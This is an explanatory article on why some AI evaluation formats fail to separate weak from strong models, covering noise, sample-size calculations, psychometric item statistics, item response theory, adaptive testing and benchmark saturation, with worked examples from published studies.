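# Why some evaluation formats cannot tell weak AI models from strong ones

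## What it takes for an evaluation to tell two models apart

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an artificial intelligence model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Most of these models are large language models, which respond to text with text and can also write code or operate other software. Researchers use evaluations to compare models, developers use them to decide whether a model is fit for release, and regulators increasingly rely on them too. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to measuring sticks. The comparison is fair, except that a benchmark's marks, unlike a ruler's, are usually not evenly spaced.

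An evaluation format is the whole procedure that produces a score: the tasks, the length of the interaction, the answers a model may give, the people who take part and the scoring rule. Each scored question, task or prompt is an item. Two formats can use exactly the same questions and still give the same model different scores, for example because one offers four answers to choose from and the other asks for a written explanation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. The harm rate they observe depends on their methods as well as on the model, and a stricter scoring rule alone can raise it.

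A format's discriminating power is how reliably it gives different scores to models that differ in the capability its designers want to measure. In *E10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the equivalent property of a clinical trial "assay sensitivity", the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. An AI evaluation's discriminating power depends on how large a score gap a given difference in capability produces, and on how much the scores vary by chance.

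### From capability to score

A model has some probability of succeeding on each item, and a more capable model usually has a higher one. A model's expected score is the average of these probabilities over all the items. A format's response curve plots expected score against capability. The gap between two models' expected scores is roughly the slope of the curve multiplied by their difference in capability.

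For tests with right and wrong answers, the curve is typically S-shaped. Psychometricians, who study mental tests, call the steepness of a single item's curve its discrimination. Suppose capability θ runs on an arbitrary scale and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−θ). A model at θ = 0 then scores 50 percent and a model at θ = 1 scores 73 percent, a gap of 23 points. If both models were four steps higher on the scale, they would score 98.2 and 99.3 percent, a gap of about one point, even though they would still be one step apart in capability. Very easy and very hard tasks produce these flat stretches at the two ends of the curve. A curve can also be flat in the middle, where the scores don't look suspicious. For example, if the people in a study ignore most of a model's advice, better advice barely changes what they achieve.

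In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether similar scores come from similar models or from a benchmark that cannot separate them. They ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks. The largest model had nearly fifty times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. For each benchmark, they computed a discriminability score by dividing the standard deviation of the models' scores by their mean, then multiplying by the square root of the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two points. The discriminability score was 0.74 for AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, 0.16 for MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, and 0.11 for the science benchmark ARC.

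Dividing by the mean raises these figures for hard benchmarks, where the mean is low. Scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, ranged only from 11 to 32 percent, compared with 56 to 95 percent on ARC, yet IFBench got 0.31. The two-point threshold is also the same for every benchmark, but on a test of fewer than 50 questions, one lucky answer raises the score by more than two points.

### Noise

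A language model often scores differently when it takes the same test twice, because it chooses its words partly at random. Wang (2025) calls this prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since the model might have scored a little higher or lower on another set of equally good questions. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if neither model ever varies its answers, the number right has a standard deviation of 5 across different draws of questions, so a gap of 2 is not unusual.

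The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score the model would get with unlimited testing. For right-or-wrong items it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of items. A model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Wang calculates that two such models must score 11 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test.

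Scores are noisier when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and scores on questions about the same passage tend to rise and fall together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the simple formula therefore understated the standard error on DROP threefold. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise, and two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

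Evaluators can reduce noise without writing new questions. If both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question removes most of the prediction noise. Wang puts the smallest detectable gap on HumanEval at 2 to 4 points when both methods are used.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much score gaps and noise each matter. They trained small models on 25 different collections of text and checked how often a benchmark ranked them in the same order as larger models trained on the same collections. They defined signal as the largest score difference between any two models, and noise as the variation in one model's score over the last saved stages of its training. Neither measure alone correlated with correct rankings, but the ratio of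 signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79. HellaSwag had little noise, but its scores were too close together to rank models with confidence, while ARC Challenge spread the models out but was too noisy. Predicting the ranking of large models from small ones is a narrower task than comparing two finished models, but small gaps and high noise cause the same problems in both.

### How many questions a comparison needs

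Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Suppose two models would succeed on fractions p1 and p2 of all the questions a format could ask. Evaluators who want 90 percent power, and who accept a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference between equal models, need about this many questions per model:

n ≈ 10.5 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The bracketed term measures the noise, since p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong score. The 10.5 comes from two safety margins. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, evaluators count only observed gaps larger than 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to exceed that threshold in 90 percent of runs, the true gap must be another 1.28 standard errors above it. The two margins add up to 3.24 standard errors, and 3.24 squared is 10.5.

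For two models with true success rates of 60 and 70 percent, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, the squared gap is 0.01, and the rule gives about 473 questions per model. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions, so if the better model succeeds on 65 percent, the number rises to about 1,960. At 61 percent, it is about 50,000.

By the same rule, a true gap of exactly 11 points on HumanEval would reach significance only about half the time, and 90 percent power requires a gap of about 18 points. Underpowered designs are common. Card and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that most experiments in which people rated language systems had too few items, too few raters or both.

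The rule assumes that each model gets its own random questions. Miller's more general version replaces the bracket with the variance of the question-by-question difference, so it accounts for the precision gained by giving both models the same questions and by asking each question more than once. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and 80 percent power, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In another, 969 questions are enough to detect a gap of 3 points, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the example assumes no randomness in the answers. With one answer per question and as much randomness as in the 198-question example, the same formula gives nearly 3,900 questions.

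### Three readings of "no difference found"

A null result, where a comparison finds no difference between two models, has three possible explanations. The models may be equal in the capability being tested. The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. Or the format may be insensitive, so that models of different capability earn nearly the same score.

Samples that are too small are a long-standing problem in medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up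 to 20 percentage points.

Adding questions fixes this problem. If two models score near 60 percent, the gap between their scores is uncertain by about 14 points either way with 100 questions each, and by 1.4 points with 10,000 each. If the measured gap is still near zero, the scores really are close. For studies of whether AI helps people do harm, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends collecting enough data for at least 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, on the grounds that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Researchers should then check a null result with an equivalence test, which requires them to show that any difference lies within bounds they set beforehand.

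Close scores still do not establish equal capability. According to the FDA guidance, two treatments also look alike if neither worked in the trial. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, likewise gives insensitivity and lack of power as separate reasons not to infer equivalence from a failure to find a difference. Extra questions do help an insensitive format, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the score gap. The table applies the sample-size rule to the S-shaped curve from earlier, with the two models in each row one step apart in capability.

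| Capability (θ) of the two models | Expected scores | Gap in points | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50.0% and 73.1% | 23.1 | about 88 |
| 2 and 3 | 88.1% and 95.3% | 7.2 | about 306 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 1.1 | about 2,000 |
| 6 and 7 | 99.75% and 99.91% | 0.16 | about 14,500 |

A flat stretch in the middle of the scale requires even more questions, because scores near 50 percent vary most by chance. Separating 50 percent from 51.1 percent takes about 43,000 questions per model. If the curve is completely flat, no number of questions can separate the models.

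Kaur expresses the same limit for red-teaming as odds. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attack shifts the odds toward "safe" by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 85 percent of safe models, a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures in a row shift them less than one failure did in the first case. If it succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds of model, a failure doesn't change the odds.

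A large sample can make an insensitive format more misleading, because the estimated difference will be near zero with a narrow margin of error, which easily passes an equivalence test on scores. According to the FDA guidance, when a trial finds a difference, that finding shows the trial was sensitive enough to detect one. A null result doesn't show this, so evaluators need other evidence of sensitivity, for instance from first running the format on models they already know to differ. The guidance also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to fix flaws that blur differences, such as patients skipping their treatment.

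Findings of little or no difference between models already count in decisions about AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below the company's higher tier of chemical and biological risk, partly because it "differed only modestly" from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and partly because several of that model's weaknesses persisted. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Union's code lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, and comparable benchmark performance is one of the criteria. If an evaluation's format is insensitive, a new model that is more dangerous than the last will get the same reassuring result as one that is equally dangerous. That result is then no evidence that the new model is no more dangerous, however many questions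 the evaluation contained.

### Separating models on the wrong quality

These calculations use only scores, so they can't show whether a score gap comes from the capability the designers meant to measure. That depends on the evaluation's validity, the degree to which a score reflects the quality people want to know about. For example, a judge who always prefers the longer of two answers will pick a wordy model over a terse one almost every time. A few dozen comparisons would then give very strong evidence about which model writes longer answers, but perhaps none about which is more accurate.

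Qian and colleagues found a possible case in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Among their ten benchmarks outside mathematics, it had the highest discriminability score, 0.40, but its ranking of the models agreed least with the rankings from similar benchmarks. It also did second worst of all 15 benchmarks on a measure of how often a larger model fails a question that a smaller model of the same family gets right. This is only a hint, because larger models are not always better and lucky guesses also produce such reversals.

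Kaur treats an adequate sample as one of several requirements. The prompts must also represent the conditions in which people will use the model, and good behavior on them must carry over to prompts outside the test. A larger sample of the same prompts doesn't help meet either of these requirements.

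## How psychometrics measures discrimination

Designers of exams and medical questionnaires have long needed to know which questions separate one test taker from another. Psychometricians developed statistics for this during the twentieth century, which can be applied to AI by treating each model as a test taker. Researchers now do this, starting with a table that shows which models succeeded on which items.

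### Classical item analysis

In the invented example below, six models attempt six items, and 1 marks a success.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
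| Upper minus lower | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 | |

The bottom row gives the upper-minus-lower index, the simplest measure of an item's discrimination. An examiner ranks the test takers by total score, forms an upper and a lower group, and subtracts the lower group's success rate on the item from the upper group's. With hundreds of test takers, examiners often use the top and bottom 27 percent. Here the groups are the top three and bottom three models. Every model in the upper group solves item 4 and none in the lower group does, so its index is 1. Every model solves item 1, so its index is 0, and removing it would not change the gaps between the models' totals. Only models in the lower group solve item 6, so its index is negative.

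The index depends on where the examiner splits the groups. Item 5 perfectly separates A and B from the other four models, but it gets only 0.67 because C, which fails it, belongs to the upper group. The item-total correlation avoids this problem by correlating success on the item with total score across all the models. Including the item in the total inflates the correlation, so psychometricians often use the score on the remaining items instead. This item-rest correlation is 0.73 for item 4 and −0.87 for item 6. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) dropped every item with an item-total correlation below 0.1, and every item that more than 95 percent of the models solved, when they prepared five benchmarks for analysis in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*.

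### Reliability and the spread of scores

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true differences between test takers. The rest comes from measurement error. *Understanding Ferguson's δ* (Terluin, Knol and colleagues, 2009) gives a simulated example in which the true scores have a variance of 8.53 and the observed scores a variance of 9.91, so the reliability is 8.53/9.91, or 0.86.

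Outside simulations nobody knows the true scores, so psychometricians estimate reliability from how well the items agree with each other. The usual estimate for a test of k items is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Totals spread far apart when the same models tend to succeed on item after item, and stay close together when different models succeed on different items. In the table, the item variances sum to 1.06 and the totals have a variance of 1.22, which gives an alpha of only 0.16. Suppose the answer key for item 6 is wrong, and A to D gave the true answer while E and F gave the answer marked correct in the key. Correcting the key changes the totals to 6, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and raises alpha to 0.85.

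High reliability in a mixed group does not guarantee that a test can separate similar models. Suppose a benchmark's typical error is 3 points. In a pool of small and large models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, its reliability is 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92. Among leading models, where the standard deviation might be 2 points, its reliability is 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31.

Ferguson's delta measures how evenly a test spreads its test takers over the possible scores. For n test takers and k right-or-wrong items, the formula is

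δ = (k + 1)(n² − Σf²) / (k n²)

where f is the number of test takers who got a particular score. Of the n² ways to pair a test taker with any test taker, including themselves, Σf² pair two equal scores. Delta is therefore 0 when everyone gets the same score and 1 when every possible score is equally common. A bell-shaped distribution gives about 0.9. In the table, two models score 5, one scores 4, two score 3 and one scores 2, so Σf² is 10 and delta is 7 × 26 / (6 × 36), or 0.84.

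*Questionnaire discrimination* (Hankins, 2007) used delta to compare two ways of scoring the same mental health questionnaire, which 14,761 people had completed. One method gave each of the 12 answers 0 or 1 point, and the other gave 0 to 3 points. Reliability was almost identical, at 0.89 and 0.88, but delta was 0.73 for the first method and 0.96 for the second. Under the first method, 54 percent of the people scored zero, so the questionnaire could not distinguish between them. An AI evaluation that replaces graded scores with pass or fail can lose differences in the same way.

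Terluin and colleagues recommended abandoning delta because it counts differences caused by measurement error the same way as real ones. The example table supports this objection, since correcting the key of item 6 raises alpha from 0.16 to 0.85 but delta only from 0.84 to 0.91. They also objected that delta describes the people tested more than the test. On one depression scale, delta was 0.295 among employees, most of whom had no symptoms, and 0.977 among patients with depressive symptoms.

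The second objection matters less to an evaluator who wants to compare a particular set of models, since a low delta correctly shows that the format gave many of them the same score, though not whether they deserved it. A high delta can also reflect an irrelevant quality such as answer length, because this kind of discrimination involves no outside criterion (Hankins, 2008, *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*).

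Delta also does not measure how far apart two scores are. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) proposes an index built on the Gini mean difference, the average gap between two test takers' scores. On the MATH 500 benchmark, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 87.6, 91 and 91.5 percent, an average gap of 2.6 points. On one of the paper's proof-writing tasks, they scored 35, 94 and 49 percent, an average gap of 39 points.

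### Item response theory

Classical statistics describe items and test takers only relative to each other. An item looks hard if weak models attempt it, and a model looks strong if its items are easy. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical methods that estimate the properties of both together and place them on a common scale. In the widely used two-parameter version, a model with ability θ succeeds on an item with probability

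P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. Software finds the values of a, b and each model's ability, θ, that best fit the observed successes and failures. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set the average ability of the models they analyze to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. More complex versions add a lower limit on the chance of success to account for lucky guesses, and an upper limit for items that even the best models sometimes miss.

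An item's information at ability θ is

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item provides the most information when its difficulty b equals the model's ability θ. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items with a = 1 at exactly the model's level provide 25 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.2. If those items were 4.5 steps too easy, the standard error would be almost 1.

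Information also determines how many questions a comparison needs. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), so two models a small distance Δ apart in ability differ in expected score by about aP(1 − P)Δ. The noise term in the earlier sample-size rule is about 2P(1 − P) for two similar models. Substituting both into that rule gives

n ≈ 21 / (I × Δ²)

Items that provide half as much information therefore require twice as many questions. The table compares models at θ = 0 and θ = 1 on four kinds of item, with the number of questions calculated from the full rule.

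| Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Expected scores of the two models | Information at θ = 0.5 | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 38% and 62% | 0.25 | about 80 |
| 1 | −4 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 0.011 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 27% and 73% | 1.00 | about 20 |
| 2 | −4 | 99.97% and 99.995% | 0.0005 | about 47,500 |

Lowering an item's difficulty, b, from 0.5 to −4 means that about 25 times as many questions are needed to tell the two models apart, even though the item's discrimination, a, stays the same. Doubling a cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter when the item's difficulty lies between the two models' abilities. When the item is far too easy, doubling a means that many more questions are needed, because a steeper curve flattens out sooner. High discrimination therefore helps only when an item's difficulty is close to the abilities of the models being compared.

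IRT also changes how a test ranks models. In the two-parameter version, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, a, so two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates. Li and colleagues compared rankings by accuracy with rankings by estimated ability for more than 3,000 models. Between 23 and 31 percent of the models moved by more than ten places, although in a list that long, ten places may reflect a tiny difference in ability.

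### Negative discrimination and wrong answer keys

An item has negative discrimination if strong models fail it more often than weak ones, as with item 6 in the example. Such an item pulls the total scores of strong and weak models together. A common cause is a wrong answer key, since better models are more likely to give the correct answer and lose the point. The ordinary two-parameter fit can hide the problem, because researchers often require the discrimination parameter *a* to be positive. The fit then gives the item a discrimination near zero or an extremely high difficulty.

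Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, designed a more direct test using 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they fitted one curve on which very able models always match the key and another on which they never do, then checked which fitted better. The "never" curve fitted better for 874 items. To check the keys, they had GPT-5.4 weigh other models' arguments for and against each one. It judged 81 percent of the 874 items to be either wrongly keyed or a matter of taste, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving aside matters of taste, 95 percent had wrong keys. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer keyed as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

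The item-rest correlation flagged wrong keys nearly as well as the new method. Of the 100 items with the lowest correlations, 98 percent had wrong keys, the same as for the new method. Of the lowest 200, 88 percent did. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing its answers hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items. A mistake that most strong models share could still make a correct key look wrong, both in the response patterns and to the judge.

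GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows why people should review a suspicious item before deleting it. Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of 165 items, although experts had written and validated the questions. On these items, weak models seemed to guess almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. If the answer keys are right, deleting the items would remove questions that today's best models get wrong but better ones might get right.

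Incorrect answer keys can also inflate some models' scores. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78 percent of the suspicious keys, compared with 38 percent for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

### Item response theory applied to benchmarks

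*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a four-parameter curve to 12 models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong for their time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and the other four were deliberately weak. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the top models had abilities well above 3.0. In the two-parameter version with a = 1, a model two units above an item's difficulty solves it 88 percent of the time, and the top models were more than two units above most items. Leading models have improved greatly since then, so these benchmarks probably separate them even less well now.

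The benchmarks with the highest item discrimination were often the least informative. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranked second of the 11 for average discrimination and last for average information. GPQA Diamond ranked last for discrimination and first for information. This can happen when curves are steep but located far below the models' abilities, as in the last row of the table above.

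Zhou and colleagues then selected smaller sets of items and compared the model rankings from each set with a reference ranking from two public arenas, where people vote on models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Among the strong models, τ was 0.24 when they used all the items. The 1,000 items with the highest discrimination gave a τ of 0.38, and the models' scores on them were nearly identical. The 1,000 most informative items gave a τ of 0.90.

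That is a large improvement, but on very few models. The values 0.24 and 0.90 match a comparison of seven models, which form 21 pairs. The informative items would then have ordered 20 pairs the same way as the reference ranking, and the full set would have ordered 13 that way. The researchers showed that their item estimates stay fairly stable when they fit different subsets of items. They did not report the same test with different subsets of models, which matters more when there are only 12 models.

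*MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger pool of 213 models and five benchmarks. It defined an item's discrimination as how much more plausible the correct answer seems to a model that knows it than to one that doesn't, and divided each benchmark's items into five groups by discrimination. Model rankings based on the highest group had an average correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from the whole benchmark, while the lowest group's correlation was negative. MuSR (a reasoning test), GPQA and MMLU-Pro had a high proportion of items with negative discrimination. The MMLU-Pro result fits Qian and colleagues' finding that small models often beat larger models from the same family on that benchmark's questions.

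Some of that agreement is built in, because the highest group's items also count toward the overall ranking. On GPQA, the items in the lowest group spread the models' scores unexpectedly widely, even though they discriminated poorly. The researchers suspect randomness, or flaws in the items that let weaker models beat stronger ones. Those items would have scored well on any index that measures only spread, such as Ferguson's delta.

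In the best case, Wang and colleagues used 2.5 percent of MMLU-Pro's items to predict the full-benchmark scores of held-out models, with an average error of 1.2 percent. This saves a lot of computing but doesn't improve the benchmark's discriminating power, since even a perfect prediction of the full score couldn't distinguish between models that the full score doesn't distinguish.

### Adaptive testing

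Because how much information an item gives depends on the test taker's ability, no single short test suits both a weak and a strong model. Adaptive tests, long used in education, give each test taker different items. The test begins with an item of medium difficulty. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the test taker's ability and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that level. The test ends after a fixed number of items or once the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

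Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to models in training. They estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested six new models, each at 61 to 94 stages of training. The table compares three methods. Rank error is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same capability. Fluctuation is how much scores jump between successive stages of training, relative to overall progress.

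| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

In a short test of 500 items, scoring models by IRT ability produced nearly all of the improvement in rank error, and choosing the items adaptively produced all of the reduction in fluctuation. Hofmann and colleagues use this result to answer the criticism that IRT makes benchmark scores noisier. They agree that it did in earlier short tests, but attribute the noise to giving every model the same items.

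The adaptive test also avoided almost all mislabeled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a random test of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, while an adaptive test of the same length contained 0.01. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's accuracy on 500 random items no longer clearly rose during the last 30 percent of its training. Its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising, so the plateau came from the choice of items and the scoring.

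Li and colleagues ended each test when the standard error was small enough. On HellaSwag, about 41 of 5,600 items were enough to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale where models ranged from about −3 to 3. Adaptive selection can lose its advantage over random selection in longer tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to predict models' full scores on eight safety benchmarks from a few items. On three of the benchmarks, predictions from ten adaptively chosen items had 18 to 34 percent less error than predictions from ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight.

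In an adaptive test, different models answer different questions, so comparisons between models depend entirely on the fitted curves. If the difficulty estimates are wrong, the ability estimates will be wrong too.

### From people to models

IRT assumes that the abilities it estimates explain why a test taker succeeds on some items and fails others. The two-parameter version usually has just one ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether a single "safety" ability could explain the results of 134 of the 192 models they had evaluated on eight benchmarks. A single ability accounted for 47 percent of the variation and fitted the data poorly. Three abilities, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77 percent and fitted acceptably. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering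 harmless requests that look harmful.

Combining such benchmarks into one test can produce negative discrimination even when every answer key is correct. If most items reward refusal, the strictest models will rank highest overall but fail items that contain harmless requests, which more permissive models answer.

Researchers can fit each benchmark separately or allow for several abilities. Hofmann and colleagues got better results with one ability per benchmark than with a single ability for all six of their benchmarks or with several abilities. Li and colleagues likewise fitted their five benchmarks separately and report acceptable or good fit for each. A single ability may therefore be a reasonable approximation within a narrow benchmark, even if it fails for a varied collection.

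Relatedness between models is a harder problem. Standard IRT methods treat test takers as independent, but many AI models share training data or descend from the same parent model. Ten slightly modified copies of one model provide little more evidence about an item than the original does, so counting them as ten test takers makes the estimates of the item's difficulty and discrimination look more precise than they are. Land and Bikel excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or above with another model's, but they acknowledge that their 114 models still amount to fewer than 114 independent ones.

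Running the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this. Repetition reduces the randomness in that model's results but doesn't add an independent test taker, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026). To get more information from each model, the paper proposes recording the probability it assigns to the correct answer as well as whether it answers correctly. In the paper's simulations, adding models with recorded probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number with only right-or-wrong results. But some developers don't disclose these probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no simple probability to record. Recording probabilities also doesn't make related models more independent.

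Discrimination estimates can also be misleading when the pool of models is small. If every model above some ability happens to succeed on an item and every model below it fails, the item will seem to have almost unlimited discrimination. In a pool of 12 models, this would happen for about 110 of 41,871 items even if every answer were a coin flip. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two halves, picking the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and estimating their discrimination again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the second estimate was only 28 percent of the first.

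Part of the remedy is statistical. When the researchers added a mild prior assumption that extreme discrimination values are rare, the items kept 68 percent. Larger pools of models also help. Land and Bikel found that 98 percent of their 100 most suspicious items had wrong answer keys when they used all 114 models, compared with 90 percent with 29 models and 71 percent with seven. Li and colleagues, who used more than 3,000 models, report that their item estimates transferred reasonably well to model families and newer models they had left out.

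None of this fully solves the problem of measuring a new model that is better than every model in the pool. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no earlier model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, because the data contain nothing to distinguish them. An adaptive test quickly moves a much stronger model on to these items, but developers cannot tell from the results which successes are more impressive. To measure such a model, they have to update the estimates with results from other strong models. If those models solve nearly everything, developers need harder items.

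## Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that nearly all models succeed, which hides the differences between them. A floor effect hides them in the same way when the test is so hard that nearly all models fail. A test can separate two models only through items on which their results differ, and a very easy or very hard test has few such items.

The 500 problems of MATH-500 come from a collection published in 2021, when the best model in the original paper solved 6.9 percent. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists five leading models that scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent on MATH-500. OpenAI's o3 missed 4 problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed 9. Only problems that one of these two models solved and the other missed can tell them apart, and there are between 5 and 13 of those, depending on how many problems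 both missed. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if Claude Opus 4 missed all four of o3's problems and five more. Even then, if two equally good models differed on five problems, all five would favor the same model one time in 16, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The test can still separate weaker models. If one solves 40 percent of the 500 problems and another solves 60 percent, their results differ on at least 100 problems. A company may therefore be able to use the test to choose between two small models even if it is useless for comparing the company's two best ones.

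### How many benchmarks no longer separate the best models

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, most of which major developers had used in at least five of their own reports. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If the top scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnant. Stagnation can come from a weakness that all current models share, from noise, or from flaws in the test, and a new kind of model may end it.

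Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a benchmark of n items:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. For MATH-500, SE is 3.4 percentage points, so the one-point gap gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from an index of 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached at least 0.7, including 14 that reached at least 0.9.

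The formula divides by √n, where the ordinary standard error divides by n. The researchers chose √n to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it makes the noise look much larger than it is. The last column of the table gives the same gaps in ordinary standard errors, calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Saturation index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
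|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is classed as highly saturated even though the difference between its first- and fifth-ranked models would be significant under the usual test. When the researchers divided by n instead, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

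The index also leaves out the second condition, that top scores are near the benchmark's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each ceiling, so they used the best observed score instead. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models score only about 79 percent. By the researchers' own definitions it is stagnant, so their count of 29 mixes stagnant benchmarks with ones whose top scores are near the ceiling.

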